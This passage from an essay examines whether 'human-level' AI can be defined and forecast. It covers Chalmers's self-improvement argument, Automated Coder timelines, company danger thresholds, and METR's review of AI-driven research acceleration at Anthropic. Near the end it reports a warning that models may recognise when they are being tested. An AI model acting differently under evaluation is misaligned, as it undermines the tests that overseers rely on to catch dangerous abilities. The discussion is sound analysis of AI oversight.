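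Using several measures doesn't remove this uncertainty from confident early forecasts, either. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. The three methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence for the date. But he had to guess which level of each measure corresponds to the Automated Coder, and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views when it chose such numbers.

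Forecasters' recent track records are better evidence about dates than any argument from definitions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports that domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks.

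These results concern the rate of progress on things that people can measure. They are a reason to move forecasts somewhat earlier, but they don't show which threshold is the right one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself. A forecaster who underestimated progress on mathematics tests may also be predicting AGI too late, but could be right that the last few abilities will take much longer than the tests suggest.

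## Forecasting and managing AI without a general human level

A forecaster who cannot define human level can ask a narrower question, such as when AI will be able to do a programmer's job. A company worried about danger can test for one dangerous ability at a time. Both still need some comparison, but only for one job or skill, which is much less than premise 1 requires. The philosopher David Chalmers tried the same approach with the argument that machines will make themselves ever more intelligent, which seems to need a general measure more than any other argument does.

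### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave that argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the argument into three steps: people will build AI as intelligent as an average human, that AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and this will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows that "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop, could prevent this.

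Every step assumes that intelligence exists and that we can compare it between systems, as Chalmers admits. He therefore offers a version that drops the word. Let G be a capacity that amplifies itself, and H any capacity that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons. The argument then needs three premises:

- Start: people can create systems with more G than people have.
- Amplification: a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G.
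- Correlation: a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H. Suppose people can build a machine that programs 10% better than they do. It can then build one at least 10% better than itself, and after 49 such generations the machines program more than 100 times as well as people. If the correlation premise holds, their reasoning has improved too.

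People matter only at the start of the self-improvement process, when they have to build a system that programs better than they do. This requires ranking people and machines by programming ability, but no view about human intelligence as a whole. Chalmers adds that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, provided it can improve itself.

The amplification premise needs more than a ranking of machines, because "10% better" is a ratio. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 for programming. Another tester converts every score *x* into 2 − 1/*x* and gets 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Both testers rank the machines identically, but ability doubles each time on the first scale and approaches a ceiling of 2 on the second. Chalmers notes that a logarithmic scale could make his original argument fail, and he asks for a measure that fits our intuitions.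 That doesn't help much with intelligence, because nobody has reliable intuitions about what twice as much of it would be. It helps more with programming, where a tester can measure something outside the programmer, such as the hours a machine needs to produce a working program.

The correlation premise brings back part of the measurement problem, because someone has to measure H in machines. But each H can have its own test, so nobody has to weigh science against weapons. It is harder to show that G and H will keep rising together. Scores on different tests rise together across today's language models, but Epoch AI pointed out that this may be only because developers pay for progress on every ability. In that case, machines could keep improving their own programming while their other abilities lagged. Chalmers considers the strength of such correlations an open question. His partial answer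 is that G need only correlate with the ability to *build* systems that have H. For example, a programmer who plays chess badly can still write a program that plays it well.

Even if the correlation premise is true, it is little use for predicting dates, because a tiny increase in H could require an enormous increase in G. The premise would hold if each step up in scientific ability took a hundredfold improvement in programming, but each step would then take 49 generations in the example above. Chalmers was not trying to give a precise date, and by "before long" he meant within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

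In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on growth assumptions they have not adequately supported. Choosing G carefully doesn't answer this objection. If a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers's version removes the need for a general measure but leaves an empirical question about how one ability grows. Researchers can now study that question because AI companies use AI to build AI.

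### Dating an achievement

Forecasters can also predict when AI will reach a specific achievement. The best-known example is probably the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the term "AGI company", but only to identify the kind of company, so the milestone doesn't depend on what AGI is.

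A company choosing between its AI and its engineers would lose everything contributed by whichever it gave up. The milestone therefore arrives when the AI alone is worth more to the company than the engineers alone. This is still a kind of human level, but it specifies which humans, which job and who judges, details that the phrase "human level" usually leaves open.

The milestone is still partly vague, even apart from the difficulty of knowing what a company would choose. Engineers may get worse at coding without AI after years of directing it, which would bring the milestone closer even if AI did not improve. It is also unclear whether someone who decides what a program should do, but writes none of it, is a software engineer.

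The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on Anthropic's proposals for slowing AI down, Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems. Yet Anthropic told METR that AI still speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working alone.

The forecast dates have moved quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Although they agree about the milestone, their medians were still about two years apart.

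The choice of model can matter far more than that. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, one of which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this parameter could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. Tightening the definition of a software engineer would do very little to narrow that 21-year range. The paper proposes an alternative model with eight parameters.

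Targets that name an achievement can also be unclear. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". This goal doesn't specify how much progress is needed, so a system that designed one useful experiment would arguably qualify.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

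Frey wanted a unit partly because he didn't see how else anyone would recognise a dangerous machine. AI companies now try to do so without one. They decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and test new models for them. These include a model's ability to spread copies of itself and to help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Under such a policy, the company promises to hold back any model that is too risky until it has adequate safeguards.

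Testing whether a model could help someone build biological weapons doesn't require ranking it against a person. Testers can compare what novices can do with and without the model. A model that fails at simple tasks, such as counting coffee mugs, could still be very dangerous by this standard. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Anthropic's "ASL-3" protections, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build such weapons.

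The word "might" leaves a lot to the evaluators' judgment, and a company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reports that when Opus 4 came out, the policy had only high-level thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated". A general measure of intelligence would not have prevented this, because a company could revise a limit of 12.4 HIU just as easily.

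### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which makes it a practical counterpart to Chalmers's G. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is close to this. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more.

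METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn studying the pace. The company supplied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR found that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. Zvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

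Calculating that 1.9 doesn't require a human score or a true zero, because it only compares two gains. Suppose a model's score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 129 in the next. The gains are 10 and 19, so the pace has increased 1.9 times. The calculation does require that equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. If we squared every score, the ratio would be about 2.2. Whether the pace has "doubled" therefore depends partly on how the scale is spaced, especially when the ratio is this close to 2.

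Assessing the baseline and the causes of the acceleration also takes judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that estimate very uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much larger figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Even if the 12 were accurate, it would not contradict a doubling. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the whole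 job would take about half as long.

Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading its later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. A factor of 1.97 is not meaningfully safer than a factor of 2, but a rule needs a specific cutoff.

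On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy permits this because it applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. The rule makes sense because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. Anthropic had already admitted to investors that it had once identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

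The drawback is that outsiders can't check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, and the filing doesn't specify which models or how much acceleration Anthropic expected. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details could help others go faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", a difficulty that a better definition of intelligence would not reduce.

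The threshold at least makes forecasts testable. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate is evidence that his forecast was too low, even though nobody has established whether AI has reached human level.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would drop the general threshold. In a 2025 essay on Normal Tech, they argue that AGI is not a milestone, and contrast it with the atomic bomb. The bomb clearly worked, and it affected the war and the world order almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, so there will be no moment when everyone sees AI cross a threshold. They expect businesses to then need decades to adopt the technology, as they did with electricity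 and computers. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world but have to define it by what a system can do, even though the effects depend heavily on how people use the system. They conclude that we can only meaningfully identify AGI in retrospect.

It can still be forecast. Economists often don't establish that a recession has begun until months later, but people still make useful forecasts of recessions. The claim about slow effects is more convincing for hospitals and law firms than for AI companies, which can use their own models immediately. If METR is right, AI had a large effect on Anthropic's research within about a year. But neither METR nor Anthropic had to decide whether the models were AGI to notice this, which supports the view that the label is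 unnecessary.

Hanna and Bender (2025) make a harsher criticism in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that the term is vague because that suits the people who use it to attract investment and avoid accountability. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous and to do most economically valuable work better than people, whereas a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it by a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no short definition. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI nevertheless helped motivate Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure, and a ten-year moratorium, passed by the House of Representatives, on state AI laws.

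Company leaders' statements in 2026 show how much the definition of AGI matters. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought AGI had been achieved. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought AGI was near and most of the way there, but he meant a system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer. An AI could meet Huang's standard by creating one popular app without coming close to Brockman's.

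Huang's and Brockman's companies benefit from excitement about AI, so Hanna and Bender are right to be suspicious. But a motive for making a claim doesn't show that it is false, and some people who expect powerful AI soon want to slow it down. It is more useful to ask Huang and Brockman which tasks they mean and check whether AI can do those tasks.

### What a list of abilities can miss

Dropping the notion of a general human level has a drawback, because a list of dangerous abilities covers only the ones somebody thought to include. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report Anthropic's warning to investors that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training. The company may not discover these until it has deployed the model and a significant safety incident has occurred. Anthropic also warned that models may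 recognise when someone is testing them, which would make tests for the listed abilities less reliable too.

Broad competence also lets a system combine abilities. Suppose a cyberattack requires five different skills, and a model has an independent 60% chance of success with each. It completes the whole attack about 8% of the time. If its chance with each skill rises by half, to 90%, it completes the attack 59% of the time, more than seven times as often. A safety team that had set an alarm at 95% for each skill would get no warning. The team could also test the whole attack, but it can't test every combination of skills, and a broadly capable system might find one that nobody had considered.

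This is a good reason to keep a general notion of capability, but it doesn't require an HIU. A safety team mainly needs to know when a model is more broadly capable than those it has already examined, so that it can look for new dangers. Composite indexes already show this fairly well, because they compare models with other models. Anthropic has a rule based on this kind of comparison. According to Freedom Bunker, a new model that advances the frontier can't be used to help develop later models for 14 days, though it can be used for safety work immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

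Someone still has to decide whether a model that is better at mathematics but worse at vision "advances the frontier", which again means deciding how much weight to give each ability. But a company that isn't sure can apply the rule anyway and wait the two weeks.
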